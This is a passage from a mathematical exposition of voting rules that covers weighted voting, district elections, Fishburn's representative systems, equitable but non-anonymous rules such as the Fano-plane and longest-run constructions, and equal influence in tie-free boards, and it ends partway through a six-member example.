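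The agreement gives the founders extra power only when they act together, while the weights always give each of them a second vote. Both rules are neutral and positively responsive, so a firm that wants those two conditions can choose either.

No other weights would reproduce the agreement. To see why, consider four votes.

- The founders vote for x and the others for y. The founders win, so x wins.
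- Founder 1 votes for y and partner 3 for x. The result is a tie.
- Founder 2 votes for y and partner 4 for x. The result is again a tie.
- Partner 5 votes for x and everyone else abstains, so x wins.

Over the four votes, each partner votes once for x and once for y. Under any system of weights, x and y would therefore have equal totals over the series, so if x won any of the votes, y would have to win at least one, but y wins none. The agreement violates a condition Fishburn calls strong duality, which requires that in any series where everyone votes equally often for x and for y, x wins at least once if and only if y does. He proves that the weighted rules are exactly the monotone rules that satisfy strong duality and let an option win when everyone votes for it.

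If everyone must vote, weights can reproduce every no-tie rule for up to five voters, but not every rule for six. With seven voters, they can reproduce fewer than one rule in eleven, and with eight, about one in 7,000. The last column of the first table shows this, and comes from *Number of N-equivalence classes of self-dual threshold functions* in OEIS, an online encyclopedia of number sequences.

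Athanasoglou and Bonkoungou give an example of a rule with eight voters that no weights can reproduce. Its minimal winning coalitions are 123, 124, 127, 234, 235, 236, 238, 257, 267, 347, 1356, 1357, 1367, 2456 and 14568, where 123 stands for voters 1, 2 and 3. If weights could reproduce this rule, the winning coalitions 236 and 347 would each have more than half of the total weight. Swapping voters 6 and 7 gives 237, which loses to 14568, and 346, which loses because its complement contains 127, so each of these would have less than half. But both pairs of coalitions include voter 3 twice and voters 2, 4, 6 and 7 once, so they must have the same combined weight.

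Athanasoglou and Bonkoungou add that no weights describe the United States federal system or the Council of the European Union. However, these are poor examples of neutral rules, because both require a proposal to meet several conditions at once, such as passing the House and the Senate, and keep the status quo if it fails any of them.

### Districts

Suppose nine voters live in three districts of three. Each district chooses by majority, and the option that wins more districts wins. Two voters in each of two districts can then secure either option, so four voters can beat five. Only 27 of the 126 possible groups of four are distributed this way. The smaller side wins in 54 of the 512 profiles in which everyone votes.

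As districts grow larger and more numerous, the smallest winning coalition shrinks towards a quarter of the electorate, because it needs just over half the voters in just over half the districts. Bartholdi and colleagues note that France, India, the United Kingdom and the United States all use variants of this system. They also describe elections with more tiers, where three districts form a region, three regions form a province, and so on. Each new tier triples the electorate but only doubles the smallest winning coalition, because winning two of the three parts is enough.

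| Tiers | Voters | Smallest winning coalition | Share of voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| 2 | 9 | 4 | 44% |
| 3 | 27 | 8 | 30% |
| 6 | 729 | 64 | 9% |

With k tiers and n = 3ᵏ voters, a coalition of 2ᵏ can win. That is n to the power log 2 / log 3, or about n⁰·⁶³, so the coalition's share of the electorate falls towards zero as the electorate grows. Every voter in this scheme is in the same position, which matters for whether such a rule can count as fair.

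District elections are neutral and monotone, but they aren't positively responsive once districts can tie. Suppose there are three districts of three voters, and one voter in each abstains. If x wins the first district 2–0, y wins the second 2–0, and the third ties 1–1, the overall result is a tie. If the abstainer in the first district now votes for x, x wins that district 3–0, but the overall result is still a tie.

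Fishburn gives a similar example with two councils of three members, where the result is a tie if the councils choose different options. Even without abstentions, an even number of districts can split equally, and further votes for x in a district it has already won don't break the tie.

A popular vote fixes this. If the districts tie, the option with more votes overall wins, so in the example x wins by four votes to three. The combined rule is positively responsive because it uses simple majority to break the ties of a neutral, monotone rule. The districts can still override the national majority, since the popular vote counts only when they tie.

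The American presidential election of 2016 shows how large an override can be. In the Federal Election Commission's official results, Hillary Clinton received 65,853,514 votes and Donald Trump 62,984,828, a difference of nearly 2.9 million. Trump won because he received 304 of the 538 electoral votes, while Clinton received 227. Nearly all states award their electors as a block to the candidate with the most votes in the state. If we count votes for other candidates as abstentions, this system is neutral between Clinton and Trump. If all their voters had switched sides, Clinton would have won the presidency with fewer votes than Trump.

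The Electoral College isn't positively responsive. If the electors split 269 to 269, the House of Representatives chooses the president, with one vote for each state's delegation. A million more votes for either candidate in a state that candidate has already won would not break the tie.

### Rules built from simple majorities

District elections apply simple majority rule twice, first to ballots and then to the districts' results. Murakami (1966), in *Formal Structure of Majority Decision*, extended May's conditions to procedures that apply majority rule repeatedly, using a logic with three values, one for each possible outcome. Fine (1972), in *Some Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Representative Decision on Two Alternatives*, and Fishburn (1973) determined exactly which rules can be built this way.

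Fishburn calls these rules representative systems. Any number of councils decide by simple majority, and their results can serve as votes in further councils. The same person can sit on several councils, and a council can count a person's ballot or another council's result more than once. Weighted voting is therefore a special case in which a single council counts some ballots more than once. A representative system cannot include a fixed vote for one option or reverse anyone's ballot.

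One of Fishburn's examples has four voters who decide by simple majority, except that voter 1's option wins when all four vote and split two against two. No weights reproduce this rule. Any two people who vote alone against each other tie, so all four weights would have to be equal, and a two–two split would then be a tie as well. A majority vote among four councils, each using weighted votes, can reproduce the rule. One council counts voter 1 twice and the others once. Each of the other three leaves out a different one of voters 2, 3 and 4, counts voter 1 once and counts the remaining two voters twice. If voters 1 and 2 oppose 3 and 4, three of the four councils side with voter 1. If voters 1 and 2 oppose each other and the rest abstain, the councils tie two against two.

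Using the national popular vote to break a tie between districts also fits the scheme. A final council gives the district result two votes and the national majority one, so the national majority matters only if the districts tie.

Rules that demand more than a bare lead are not representative systems. If only one person votes, and that person's ballot can ever affect the result, a representative system must choose what they voted for, because every council that takes account of them either follows them or ties. A rule that declares a tie unless everyone agrees would declare a tie in this case, and so would any vote-lead rule that requires a lead of two or more.

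Fishburn's exact condition extends the test from one profile to an odd number of profiles arranged in a circle, where anyone who votes for y in one profile votes for x in both neighbouring profiles. If at least one person whose ballot can matter votes for x more often than for y across these profiles, x must win in at least one of them. Fishburn proves that a rule is a representative system if and only if it meets this condition, is neutral and monotone, and lets an option win when everyone votes for it. He concedes that the condition is hard to defend as something a group should want.

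Some plausible-looking rules are neutral and monotone but cannot be produced by any system of councils. One example uses five voters and five profiles in which the opponents of x are, in turn, voters 2 and 4, 3 and 5, 1 and 4, 2 and 5, and 1 and 3. In every profile x leads by three to two, and no voter opposes x in two consecutive profiles, counting the last and first as consecutive. The rule declares a tie in these five profiles and their reversals, and otherwise follows the majority.

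Positive responsiveness guarantees that a neutral rule meets the condition. Suppose that x won none of the profiles in such a circle. Reversing any profile gives one that is at most as favourable to x as its neighbour. If y won a profile, x would win its reverse by neutrality, and then the neighbouring profile by monotonicity. So y can't win any profile, and they are all ties. The tie clause then requires each profile to be the exact reverse of its neighbour, because any difference in x's favour would break the tie. Since the circle contains an odd number of reversals, going round it once shows that every ballot equals its own reverse, which is possible only if everyone abstained throughout.

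Every neutral and positively responsive rule, including the partnership agreement, is therefore a representative system. The table shows how the classes overlap for five neutral and monotone rules.

| Rule | Weights can reproduce it | Positively responsive | Built from simple majorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Partnership agreement | no | yes | yes |
| Three districts of three, no tie-break | no | no | yes |
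| One dictator | yes, if the others have weight 0 | no | yes |
| A tie unless everyone agrees | no | no | no |

Fishburn's theorem also covers the eight-voter rule that no weights can reproduce. An override rule that uses the eight-voter rule's winning coalitions as its overriding coalitions, with simple majority as the fallback, is neutral and positively responsive. Some hierarchy of councils therefore gives the same results as this override rule, but the theorem doesn't specify how many councils are needed.

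## Equal roles without anonymity

When nine voters are split into three equal districts, four voters can beat five. Under the partnership agreement, two partners can beat three. Neither rule is anonymous, but the agreement gives extra power to two particular people, whereas any of the nine voters can belong to a winning coalition of four. To separate these rules, we need a condition that is weaker than anonymity but still excludes privileged voters.

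### Symmetries and roles

A symmetry of a rule is a reshuffling of the voters that leaves the outcome of every profile unchanged. Exchanging the two founders is a symmetry of the partnership agreement, and so is any reshuffling of the other three partners. Combining these gives 2 × 6 = 12 symmetries out of the 120 ways to reshuffle five people, and none of the 12 puts a founder in the place of a non-founder.

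Anonymity requires every reshuffling of the voters to be a symmetry of the voting rule. Bartholdi and colleagues use a weaker condition, calling a rule equitable if, for any two voters, some symmetry of the rule maps the first to the second.

The district election meets this condition. Voters 1 to 3 live in the first district, 4 to 6 in the second and 7 to 9 in the third. Reshuffling people within a district doesn't change the result, and neither does exchanging whole districts. That gives 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 1,296 symmetries out of 362,880 reshufflings. Exchanging the first two districts puts voter 1 in the place of voter 4, and then exchanging places 4 and 5 carries voter 1 to the place of voter 5. The rule still isn't anonymous. If voters 1, 2, 4 and 5 vote for x and the rest for y, x wins two districts, but if voters 1 and 9 exchange ballots, x wins only one.

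Organisations usually write their voting rules before they know who will vote. A university may give the chair of each hiring committee the first say, and only later appoint Alex as chair and Bailey as an ordinary member. Bartholdi and colleagues therefore describe a rule as a set of roles that people fill later. If the rule is anonymous, every assignment of people to roles produces the same rule, so nobody cares who holds which role. Under an equitable rule, people may care how the others are placed, but not which role they hold themselves.

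Suppose Ann must choose between seat 1 and seat 5 in the district election, and an opponent then seats the other eight people. For every seating the opponent could choose with Ann in seat 1, there is a seating with Ann in seat 5 that produces the same rule, so she has no reason to prefer either seat. On the hiring committee, by contrast, she would prefer to be the chair.

Ann does care where her allies sit. If five of the nine voters want x, x wins when they are split two, two and one across the districts, and loses when they are split three, one and one. Equity only requires the seats to be equivalent before anyone's preferences are known, so some seatings can still be better for Ann than others once people have opinions.

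An equitable rule also gives every voter the same chance of being decisive. A symmetry that carries voter 1 to voter 5 turns each profile in which voter 1 is decisive into one in which voter 5 is. In the district election, a voter is decisive when the other two voters in the district disagree and the other two districts disagree, so everyone's chance is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Under simple majority rule with nine voters, it would be 35/128, or about 0.27. The converse fails. In *Existence of Fair Resolute Voting Rules*, Dhar, Mittal and Thomas (2026) give an example of a rule that gives voters equal influence but is not equitable.

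The mathematician John Isbell studied an equivalent condition in 1960, for voters who must choose one of the options. Simple majority rule satisfies it for any odd number of voters. With an even number, the rule also needs an equitable way to break ties, which exists for some even numbers but not others. Packel (1980), in *Transitive Permutation Groups and Equipotent Voting Rules*, called the condition equipotency and proposed it as an alternative to anonymity in May's theorem. He found that this change allows rules other than simple majority, and that adding two further conditions excludes them. He also used a rule's symmetries to find its committees. In the district election, every symmetry moves a district as a whole, so one could identify the districts from the symmetries alone.

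### Row-and-column committees

Equitable voting rules can let a minority win even without districts. Bartholdi and colleagues describe a university in which every professor belongs to one department and one university-wide committee. Suppose we arrange 25 professors in a square, with five departments as rows and five committees as columns. An option wins if everyone in some row and everyone in some column votes for it. Otherwise, simple majority decides.

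In a 5 × 5 grid of 25 voters, a row and a column share one person, so together they form a cross of 5 + 5 − 1 = 9 people. If these nine vote for x and the other 16 vote for y, x wins, which makes this an override rule. Two crosses can never unanimously support different alternatives, because the row of one meets the column of the other. The rule is also neutral and positively responsive. A single row could not have the same power, since two different rows have no member in common and might disagree.

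Exchanging two rows or two columns is a symmetry of the rule. Such exchanges can carry any person to any other position. For example, exchanging rows 1 and 4 and then columns 2 and 5 carries the person in row 1, column 2 to row 4, column 5. The rule is therefore equitable, but it is not anonymous. In the vote that x wins with nine votes to 16, if a member of the cross exchanges ballots with someone outside it, x no longer has a complete row and column, and y wins.

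The rule seldom overrides the majority. Nine voters can defeat the other 16 only if they form a cross, and just 25 of the 2,042,975 possible groups of nine do. A group of 12 or fewer can contain at most one cross, because two crosses together have at least 13 members. A minority that contains a given cross has up to three more members from the other 16 people, so there are 1 + 16 + 120 + 560 = 697 such minorities for each cross. Counting both options, the minority wins in 2 × 25 × 697 = 34,850 of the 33.5 million profiles in which everyone votes, or about one in a thousand.

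The arrangement depends on the size of the electorate. With 24 voters, we can use four rows of six, and a cross again has nine members. With 26 voters, we need two rows of 13, and a cross has 14 members, which is a majority. With a prime number such as 23, the only arrangement is a single row, so a cross contains everyone and the rule is simple majority rule.

### Seven voters and seven lines

With seven voters, three people can beat four under an equitable rule. Number the voters 1 to 7 and take these seven groups:

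124, 235, 346, 457, 156, 267, 137.

Each group comes from the one before it by adding 1 to every number, with 1 following 7. Any two groups share exactly one voter. This pattern is the Fano plane, with voters as points and groups as lines. The override construction gives a rule in which a line wins whenever its three members agree, and simple majority decides otherwise. Adding 1 to every voter's number is a symmetry of this rule, and repeating it carries any voter to any other, so the rule is equitable.

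When everyone votes, the majority fallback is never used, because exactly one side contains a line. In a four-to-three vote, the majority can be any of 35 groups of four. Of these, 28 consist of a line and one more person, and each of the other seven consists of everyone outside a line. The three therefore beat the four only when they form a line, which happens in seven profiles for each option, for a total of 14 out of 128.

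Dhar and colleagues give a formula for a voter's chance of being decisive under neutral, monotone rules that never produce ties. With n voters, the chance is the number of winning coalitions that include the voter, divided by 2ⁿ⁻², minus 1. With seven voters, the divisor is 32.

| Size of coalition | Winning coalitions with voter 1, line rule | Winning coalitions with voter 1, simple majority |
|---|---|---|
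| 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 16 | 20 |
| 5 | 15 | 15 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 41 | 42 |
| Decisive chance | 9/32 | 10/32 |

Each voter has slightly less influence under the line rule than under simple majority rule. Under majority rule, voter 1 is decisive in the 20 cases, out of 64, where the other six split three to three. Under the line rule, voter 1's ballot no longer matters in eight of these cases, because one side already forms a line. Voter 1 becomes decisive in six other cases, where two people who form a line with voter 1 face the other four, for a total of 18.

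Bartholdi and colleagues extend the pattern to q² + q + 1 voters for any prime q, with q + 1 voters on each line. For q = 3, four voters can beat the other nine, and for q = 5, six can beat the other 25.

### The longest run on a circle

These patterns work only for certain numbers of voters, so Bartholdi and colleagues also propose a rule that works for any number. The voters sit in a circle, and a run is a block of neighbours who all vote for the same option, x or y. If one run is strictly longer than all the others, its option wins. Otherwise, simple majority decides. Rotating the circle leaves the rule unchanged and can move any voter to any other voter's seat, so the rule is equitable.

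With 25 voters numbered 0 to 24 around a circle, the coalition 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 10, 15, 20 always wins, because it has a run of at least five and leaves the other voters no run longer than four. The same design works for every n, using a block of √n neighbours and then a voter at every √n-th seat around the circle. With √n rounded up throughout, the coalition has at most 2√n − 1 members.

As printed, however, the rule isn't monotone. Suppose ten voters sit in a circle and vote

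−, −, +, 0, +, −, −, +, 0, +.

The two longest runs both belong to y and have two members each. Neither is strictly longest, so the majority decides, and the vote is tied at four each. If the first voter abstains instead of voting for y, one of these runs shrinks to one member, the other becomes the only longest run, and y wins. A change in x's favor has therefore moved x from a tie to a defeat.

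The rule can violate positive responsiveness even when everyone votes. Suppose 21 people sit in a circle, voters 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 11, 14, 15, 16 and 19 vote for y, and the other eleven vote for x. The longest runs, 1–3 and 14–16, are tied at three voters each, so x wins by its majority of eleven to ten. If voter 3 switches to x, 14–16 becomes the only longest run, and y wins with nine votes against twelve. So if voter 3 prefers y, they do better by voting for x.

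Bartholdi and colleagues define the rule in the same way in their *Econometrica* article, although they use it to prove that a positively responsive rule of this kind exists for every n. The theorem is still true, and the proof can be repaired by comparing the longest run for x with the longest run for y, letting the longer one win, and letting the majority decide if they are equal. A ballot that moves towards x can never shorten x's longest run or lengthen y's, so the comparison is monotone. It is also neutral, and since simple majority settles its ties, the whole rule is positively responsive. The coalitions described above still win, because their longest run is longer than any run their opponents can form.

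*On Symmetric Intersecting Families* (Ellis, Kalai and Narayanan, 2017) had already used the corrected comparison to study which families of overlapping groups give all their members equal roles. The paper proves that two winning groups must overlap. Suppose two groups each have a longer run than their opponents, and take the longest run in either group. If the other group had no member in this run, its opponents would have a run at least as long as its own longest run, which contradicts the assumption.

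### How small a winning coalition can be

In all these examples, the winning coalitions have at least √n members. Bartholdi and colleagues prove that this holds for every equitable rule. Let W be a winning coalition with w members under an equitable rule with g symmetries.

1. Sort the symmetries by where they send voter 1. Since the rule is equitable, some symmetry carries voter 5 to voter 8, and applying it after each symmetry that sends 1 to 5 gives a different symmetry that sends 1 to 8. We can also go back, so these two piles are equally large. The same holds for all n piles, so each contains g/n symmetries. Nothing here depends on starting with voter 1.
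2. A symmetry carries W to another winning coalition. Any two winning coalitions share a member, so the symmetry must send some member of W to a member of W.
3. There are w² ways to choose a member to send and a member to receive. Each choice accounts for g/n symmetries, so together they account for at most w² × g/n. They have to account for all g, so w² ≥ n.

The two founders therefore could not keep their power under any equitable rule once the firm had more than four partners. Ellis and colleagues add that a winning coalition of two or more must be larger than √n. The symmetry that leaves everyone in place keeps all w members of W in W, so step 3 counts it more than once, and w² must exceed n. With 100 voters, a winning coalition needs at least 11 members.

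For 7 voters, the bound is exact. The line 124 has nine pairs of a sender and a receiver. In three, the sender and receiver are the same voter. The other six correspond to the six ways of turning the circle of seven numbers, because each difference from 1 to 6 occurs once between members of the line.

The same idea gives smaller winning coalitions than the longest-run rule. We need a set of seats on a circle such that every distance around the circle occurs between two members. Such a set overlaps all its rotated copies, so an override rule can make all the copies winning coalitions. Banakh and Gavrylkiv (2017), in *Difference Bases in Cyclic Groups*, prove that for n voters there is always such a set with at most 1.5√n members. The factor falls to about 1.40 for nine or more voters, and to less than 1.155 for extremely large n.

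The table compares the smallest winning coalitions of several equitable rules. The row for rotated sets gives the largest size that Banakh and Gavrylkiv's result allows, and the last row gives the smallest whole number above √n.

| | 9 voters | 81 voters | 729 voters | 6,561 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority rule | 5 | 41 | 365 | 3,281 |
| Tiers of three districts | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
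| Rows and columns | 5 | 17 | 53 | 161 |
| Rotated sets, at most | 4 | 12 | 37 | 113 |
| Lower bound | 4 | 10 | 28 | 82 |

Nobody knows whether the factor can always approach 1 as n grows. Ellis and colleagues show that the exact minimum depends on the arithmetic properties of n. With 43 voters, the first whole number above √43 is seven. A coalition of seven has 42 ordered pairs of different members, so each of the 42 turns of the circle would have to match exactly one pair. The coalition's rotated copies would then form a pattern like the Fano plane but with seven people on each line, and no such pattern exists. Other equitable rules can't do better, because Bartholdi and colleagues prove that when n is prime, the voters under any equitable rule can be arranged in a circle so that turning it is a symmetry of the rule. With 43 voters, a winning coalition therefore needs at least eight members.

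√n voters are a tiny share of a large electorate, but Bartholdi and colleagues point out that in an election with 140 million voters, √n still means coordinating nearly 12,000 people. They also compare it with simple majority rule. If 10,000 people vote and all but 200 of them flip coins, a bloc of 200 gets its way about 98 per cent of the time. In a 100-by-100 square of committees, a cross of 199 people always gets its way, even if the other 9,801 all vote against it, though its members must sit in the right places. Blocs of this size therefore already matter under simple majority rule, but only if the other votes largely cancel out.

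### How often a minority wins

A rule with small winning coalitions may still let minorities win only rarely. If 100 voters are arranged in a ten-by-ten square and each votes by flipping a fair coin, a given cross of 19 voters is unanimous with probability 2/2¹⁹. There are 100 crosses, so the override applies in fewer than one profile in 2,600.

The repaired longest-run rule overrides the majority far more often. With 10,000 voters choosing by coin flip, each side's longest run has about a dozen members, and a typical lead of 100 votes only slightly raises the majority's chance of having the longer one. The two runs are equally long in about 17 per cent of profiles, and the majority then decides. Overall, the outcome contradicts the majority in a little under 40 per cent of profiles. A single ballot is also much less likely to be decisive than under simple majority rule, where the chance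 is of order 1/√n. Kahn, Kalai and Linial proved that some voter must always have a chance of being decisive of at least a constant times (log n)/n, and Ellis and colleagues note that the longest-run comparison comes within a constant factor of this minimum.

But equity limits how often a clearly smaller side can win. Suppose a neutral, monotone rule applies to a large electorate in which 40 per cent of the voters choose x and the rest choose y. Under a dictator, x wins whenever the dictator is among the 40 per cent, which is true of 40 per cent of the possible groups of that size. The Erdős–Ko–Rado theorem, a result about overlapping groups, implies that no neutral, monotone rule can give x a larger share. Under the partnership agreement, x wins if both founders support it, which is true of about 16 per cent of these groups, however large the firm becomes.

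Under an equitable rule, this share must fall to zero as the electorate grows. Ellis and colleagues prove that if a minority remains a fixed fraction of the electorate, below one half, the share of groups of that size that win is at most about n⁻ᶜ, where c is a positive number that depends on the fraction. They prove this with a threshold theorem. As the chance that each voter supports x rises, x's chance of winning goes from almost 0 to almost 1 within a range that narrows as n grows. By neutrality, x wins exactly half the time when support is 50 per cent, so in a large electorate x is almost certain to lose when support is slightly lower.

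The limit still allows narrow minorities to win. Under the longest-run comparison, a fixed proportion of sides that trail by about n/log n votes win, and Ellis and colleagues conjecture that for most minority sizes no equitable rule has more winning coalitions than this one. For 10,000 voters, n/log n is about 1,100 votes, much more than the typical lead of about 100 when voters choose by coin flip.

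### Equal roles for pairs and larger groups

An equitable rule gives single voters equal roles but may treat pairs of voters differently. In the district election, if Ann and Bailey live in the same district, no symmetry can carry them to two people in different districts. Bartholdi and colleagues call a rule k-equitable if, for any two ordered lists of k different voters, some symmetry carries the first list to the second, person by person. This means that any k people can take any k roles, and the others can be assigned the remaining roles so that the rule stays the same. When k = 1, this is equity, and when k equals the number of voters, it is anonymity.

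The row-and-column rule isn't 2-equitable, because two people in the same row can't take the places of two people who share neither a row nor a column. The longest-run rule isn't either, because two neighbours can't take the places of two people on opposite sides of the circle.

The line rule for seven voters is 2-equitable. Voters 1 to 7 can be given the labels 001, 010, 100, 011, 110, 111 and 101, so that three voters form a line exactly when their labels together have an even number of 1s in each position. For example, 124 is a line because its labels are 001, 010 and 011. Any two members of a line therefore determine the third. A symmetry can send voters 1, 2 and 3 to any three places that don't form a line, and the label rule then determines where the other four go. There are 7 places for voter 1, 6 for voter 2 and 4 for voter 3, so the rule has 168 symmetries, and these can send voters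 1 and 2 to any two places. The rule isn't 3-equitable, because a symmetry always sends a line to a line.

For most electorate sizes, such patterns don't exist. Bartholdi and colleagues prove that for almost every n, the only neutral, positively responsive and 2-equitable rule is simple majority rule. "Almost every" means that the proportion of exceptions among the numbers up to N falls to zero as N grows. The proof uses a 1982 result in group theory, which implies at most 3N/log N exceptions once N is large. When N is a billion, that limit is still about 14 per cent of the numbers up to N, so the proportion may fall quite slowly.

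In some exceptional cases, where n is one more than a power of a prime, there is a 3-equitable rule with a winning coalition of at most 6√n log n members. With 1,000,004 voters, that is about 83,000 people, or 8 per cent. The bound is smaller than half the electorate only above roughly 13,000 voters, but Bartholdi and colleagues expect that smaller coalitions exist. Their proof chooses the coalition partly at random. The rule has fewer than n³ symmetries, and each has a small chance of sending the coalition to a copy that shares no members with it. These chances add up to less than 1, so at least one possible coalition overlaps all its copies.

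At k = 4, exceptions exist only with 24 or fewer voters. With 23 voters, there is a family of 253 groups of seven, any two of which overlap, and its symmetries can carry any four voters to any other four. Letting these groups override the majority gives a 4-equitable rule under which seven voters can beat the other 16. At k = 6, there are no exceptions with at least six voters, so 6-equity can replace anonymity in May's theorem.

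This last result depends on the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with a very long proof. The classification implies that if a set of symmetries can carry any six voters to any other six, it contains either all reshufflings or all the even ones. A reshuffling is even if an even number of two-person swaps can produce it. We still need to show that even reshufflings are enough for May's theorem.

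Bartholdi and colleagues say that invariance under even reshufflings of the voters is enough for anonymity, and this is true when there are at least four voters. Take any profile and suppose two voters exchange ballots. There are only three possible ballots, +1, −1 and 0, so at least two voters in the profile have cast the same one. Exchanging those two identical ballots first changes nothing. The two exchanges together are an even reshuffling, so they do not change the outcome. The original exchange therefore does not change it either, and the rule is anonymous.

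With three voters, the argument fails when one votes for x, one votes for y and one abstains, because no two ballots match. Under the rule with rotating duels, voter 1 beats voter 2, voter 2 beats voter 3 and voter 3 beats voter 1 when the third person abstains. The even reshufflings of three people rotate them around a circle, so they leave this rule unchanged. Of the 45 neutral and positively responsive rules for three voters, only three are equitable: simple majority rule, the rule with rotating duels and the one that reverses its duels.

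None of these three rules lets one person beat two. When everyone votes, seven voters is the smallest electorate in which a neutral, positively responsive and equitable rule can let a minority win. With five or six voters, a minority has at most two members, which is less than both √5 and √6.

### Options on a line

The same weakening of anonymity also makes sense when there are more than two options. *Equitable Voting with Many Alternatives* (Kivinen, 2025) studies options that lie on a left–right line, such as the size of a budget. Each voter names a favourite point and, on either side of it, prefers options closer to it. A standard method is to choose the median (the middle one) of the voters' favourite points. Generalized median voter rules add some fixed extra points before taking the median, and all of them are anonymous.

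If voters live in districts, we can instead take the median favourite point in each district and then the median of those medians. Suppose the favourite points in three districts of three voters are 2, 2, 9; 3, 3, 9; and 8, 9, 9. The district medians are 2, 3 and 9, so the outcome is 3. The median of all nine points is 8, and five of the nine voters want 8 or more.

Kivinen shows that this median of medians is equitable and cannot be manipulated, although it isn't a generalized median voter rule. False reports fail for the same reason at both levels. A voter whose favourite lies above the district's median can change that median only by reporting a number below it, which lowers it. A lower district median can never raise the final outcome, and it can't lower an outcome that is already above the voter's favourite, so the false report never helps.

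Kivinen also finds equitable rules of this kind that can't be manipulated and whose winning coalitions, as with two options, are a vanishing fraction of the electorate. Group theory again helps show that, under additional conditions, equity can single out the generalized median voter rules.

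## Equal influence when ties are not allowed

Simple majority rule produces a tie when an even number of voters split equally. A board of six that must reach a decision therefore needs a rule that prevents ties, and the usual remedy is to give the chair a casting vote. The chair then has more influence than the other five members, who may wonder whether some rule could settle every vote while giving all six equal influence.

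A rule that is both anonymous and neutral cannot avoid ties, because those two conditions force a tie whenever the votes are equally split. With two voters, the only neutral and positively responsive rules are simple majority rule and the two ranked lists of dictators. Banning ties removes simple majority rule and leaves only the two lists.

Xia (2022) notes in *Most Equitable Voting Rules* that this conflict between anonymity, neutrality and always having one winner is so familiar that people treat it as folklore. Moulin proved that, when voters rank m options, the conflict arises exactly when m is a sum of divisors of the number of voters, excluding 1 and allowing repeats. Two voters ranking three options avoid the conflict, because no sum of 2s makes 3, but any rule that meets all three conditions must sometimes choose an option both voters rank last. If one voter ranks the options a,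 b, c and the other b, a, c, then swapping a and b gives the same pair of ballots, so neither a nor b can win and the rule must choose c.

Xia proposes that a group that must avoid ties should break the conditions only in profiles where every no-tie rule breaks them. With two options, these profiles are the even splits, which make up 20 of the 64 full-turnout profiles for a board of six and about 8 per cent for 100 voters. The chair's casting vote already meets this standard, so the standard doesn't help the other five members.

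### Two measures of influence

The chair with a casting vote decides the outcome whenever the other five members split three to two. This happens in 20 of 32 cases, so the chair's chance of being decisive is 5/8, compared with 1/4 for each other member.

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed another measure in 1954. Voters join a coalition one at a time in random order until one of them turns it from losing to winning. A voter's Shapley–Shubik index is the probability of being that voter, so the indices of all voters add up to 1. On the board, the chair turns the coalition into a winning one when third or fourth in the order, so the chair's index is 1/3. The others share the remaining 2/3 equally, or 2/15 each.

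The two measures weight the possible votes differently. Decisive chance treats all 32 ways the others can vote as equally likely, so close votes count the most. In a random order, a voter is equally likely to have any number of the others ahead of them, from none to all five, so lopsided votes count for more. We can also get the Shapley–Shubik index by having each voter flip a coin with the same bias and averaging the decisive chance over every bias from 0 to 1.

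### Which electorates allow equal influence

With an odd number of voters, simple majority rule gives everyone equal influence, whether measured by the Shapley–Shubik index or by the chance of being decisive. Dhar and colleagues settled the even case in February 2026. For an even number of voters, a neutral, monotone rule without ties can give everyone the same Shapley–Shubik index exactly when that number is not a power of 2. Such a rule can give everyone the same chance of being decisive for every even number except 2, 4 and 8.

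Most of this comes from a stronger requirement, equal coalition counts, under which every voter belongs to the same number of winning coalitions of each size. This is equivalent to every voter having the same chance of being decisive when votes are determined by independent flips of a coin, whatever its bias, so it makes voters equal by both measures.

Whether all voters in an even electorate can have equal coalition counts depends on the groups containing exactly half the voters. For each half-size group, a no-tie rule lets either that group or its complement win, but not both, so half of these groups win. Each contains half the voters, so the average voter belongs to half of the winning ones, or a quarter of all half-size groups. If the counts are equal, every voter belongs to exactly that many, so the number of half-size groups must be divisible by four.

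| Voters | Half-size groups | A quarter of them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 20 | 5 |
| 8 | 70 | 17.5 |
| 10 | 252 | 63 |
| 12 | 924 | 231 |
| 16 | 12,870 | 3,217.5 |

The quarter is a whole number unless the number of voters is a power of 2. Whenever it is whole, Dhar and colleagues construct a rule that gives every voter equal influence. With ten voters, nine sit in a circle and voter 10 stays outside. There are 126 ways to choose four people from the circle. Two choices belong to the same family if rotating the circle turns one into the other, which gives 14 families of nine. The rule uses any seven of these families. In an even split, voter 10's side wins if the other four people on it form a group from one of the seven families, and loses otherwise. In all other votes the larger side wins. Voter 10 therefore belongs to 7 × 9 = 63 winning groups of five. The other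 nine voters have equal counts because rotating the circle doesn't change the rule, and dividing the remaining places in the winning groups among them gives 63 each. With eight voters the same method produces five families, which can't be divided in half.

The Shapley–Shubik index fails for powers of 2 for a related reason. With four voters, let w₁ to w₄ be the numbers of winning coalitions of each size that contain a given voter. The voter's index is

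−1 + ½(w₁ + w₂/3 + w₃/3 + w₄).

If the four voters had equal indices, each index would be 1/4. Setting the formula equal to 1/4 and clearing the fractions gives 15 = 6w₁ + 2w₂ + 2w₃ + 6w₄. The left side is odd and the right side is even, so the indices cannot all be equal. The denominators 1, 3, 3 and 1 are the numbers of ways to choose the voter's partners in coalitions of one, two, three and four voters. Whenever the number of voters is a power of 2, all such denominators are odd, and the same contradiction follows.

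Equal decisive chances are easier to achieve because a voter's chance depends only on the total number of winning coalitions they belong to, so having too few of one size can be offset by having more of another. With eight voters, however, this still doesn't allow a winning pair. Suppose voters 1 and 2 form one. All 64 groups containing both of them win. Of the groups containing just one of the two, 64 win, and equal chances require 32 for each voter, so everyone must belong to 96 winning coalitions. But every winning coalition has to overlap the pair, and exactly 96 groups contain voter 3 and at least one of the pair. All of them must therefore win, including {1,3}. By the same argument, {2,4} must win. But {1,3} and {2,4} share no member, so they cannot both win.

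A longer count rules out winning coalitions of three. If no coalition smaller than four wins, the 17.5 in the table rules out the remaining cases. For 16, 32 and higher powers of 2, Dhar and colleagues rely on a construction Meyerowitz published in 1995. Voters under such a rule have equal influence when the coins are fair, but their Shapley–Shubik indices must differ, so some have more influence than others once the coins are biased.

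### Ten winning triples

For the board of six, the circle method gives a particularly good rule. Seat members 1 to 5 in a circle and leave member 6 outside. If the vote is three to three, the winning side is one of these triples:

126, 236, 346, 456, 156, 124, 235, 134, 245, 135.

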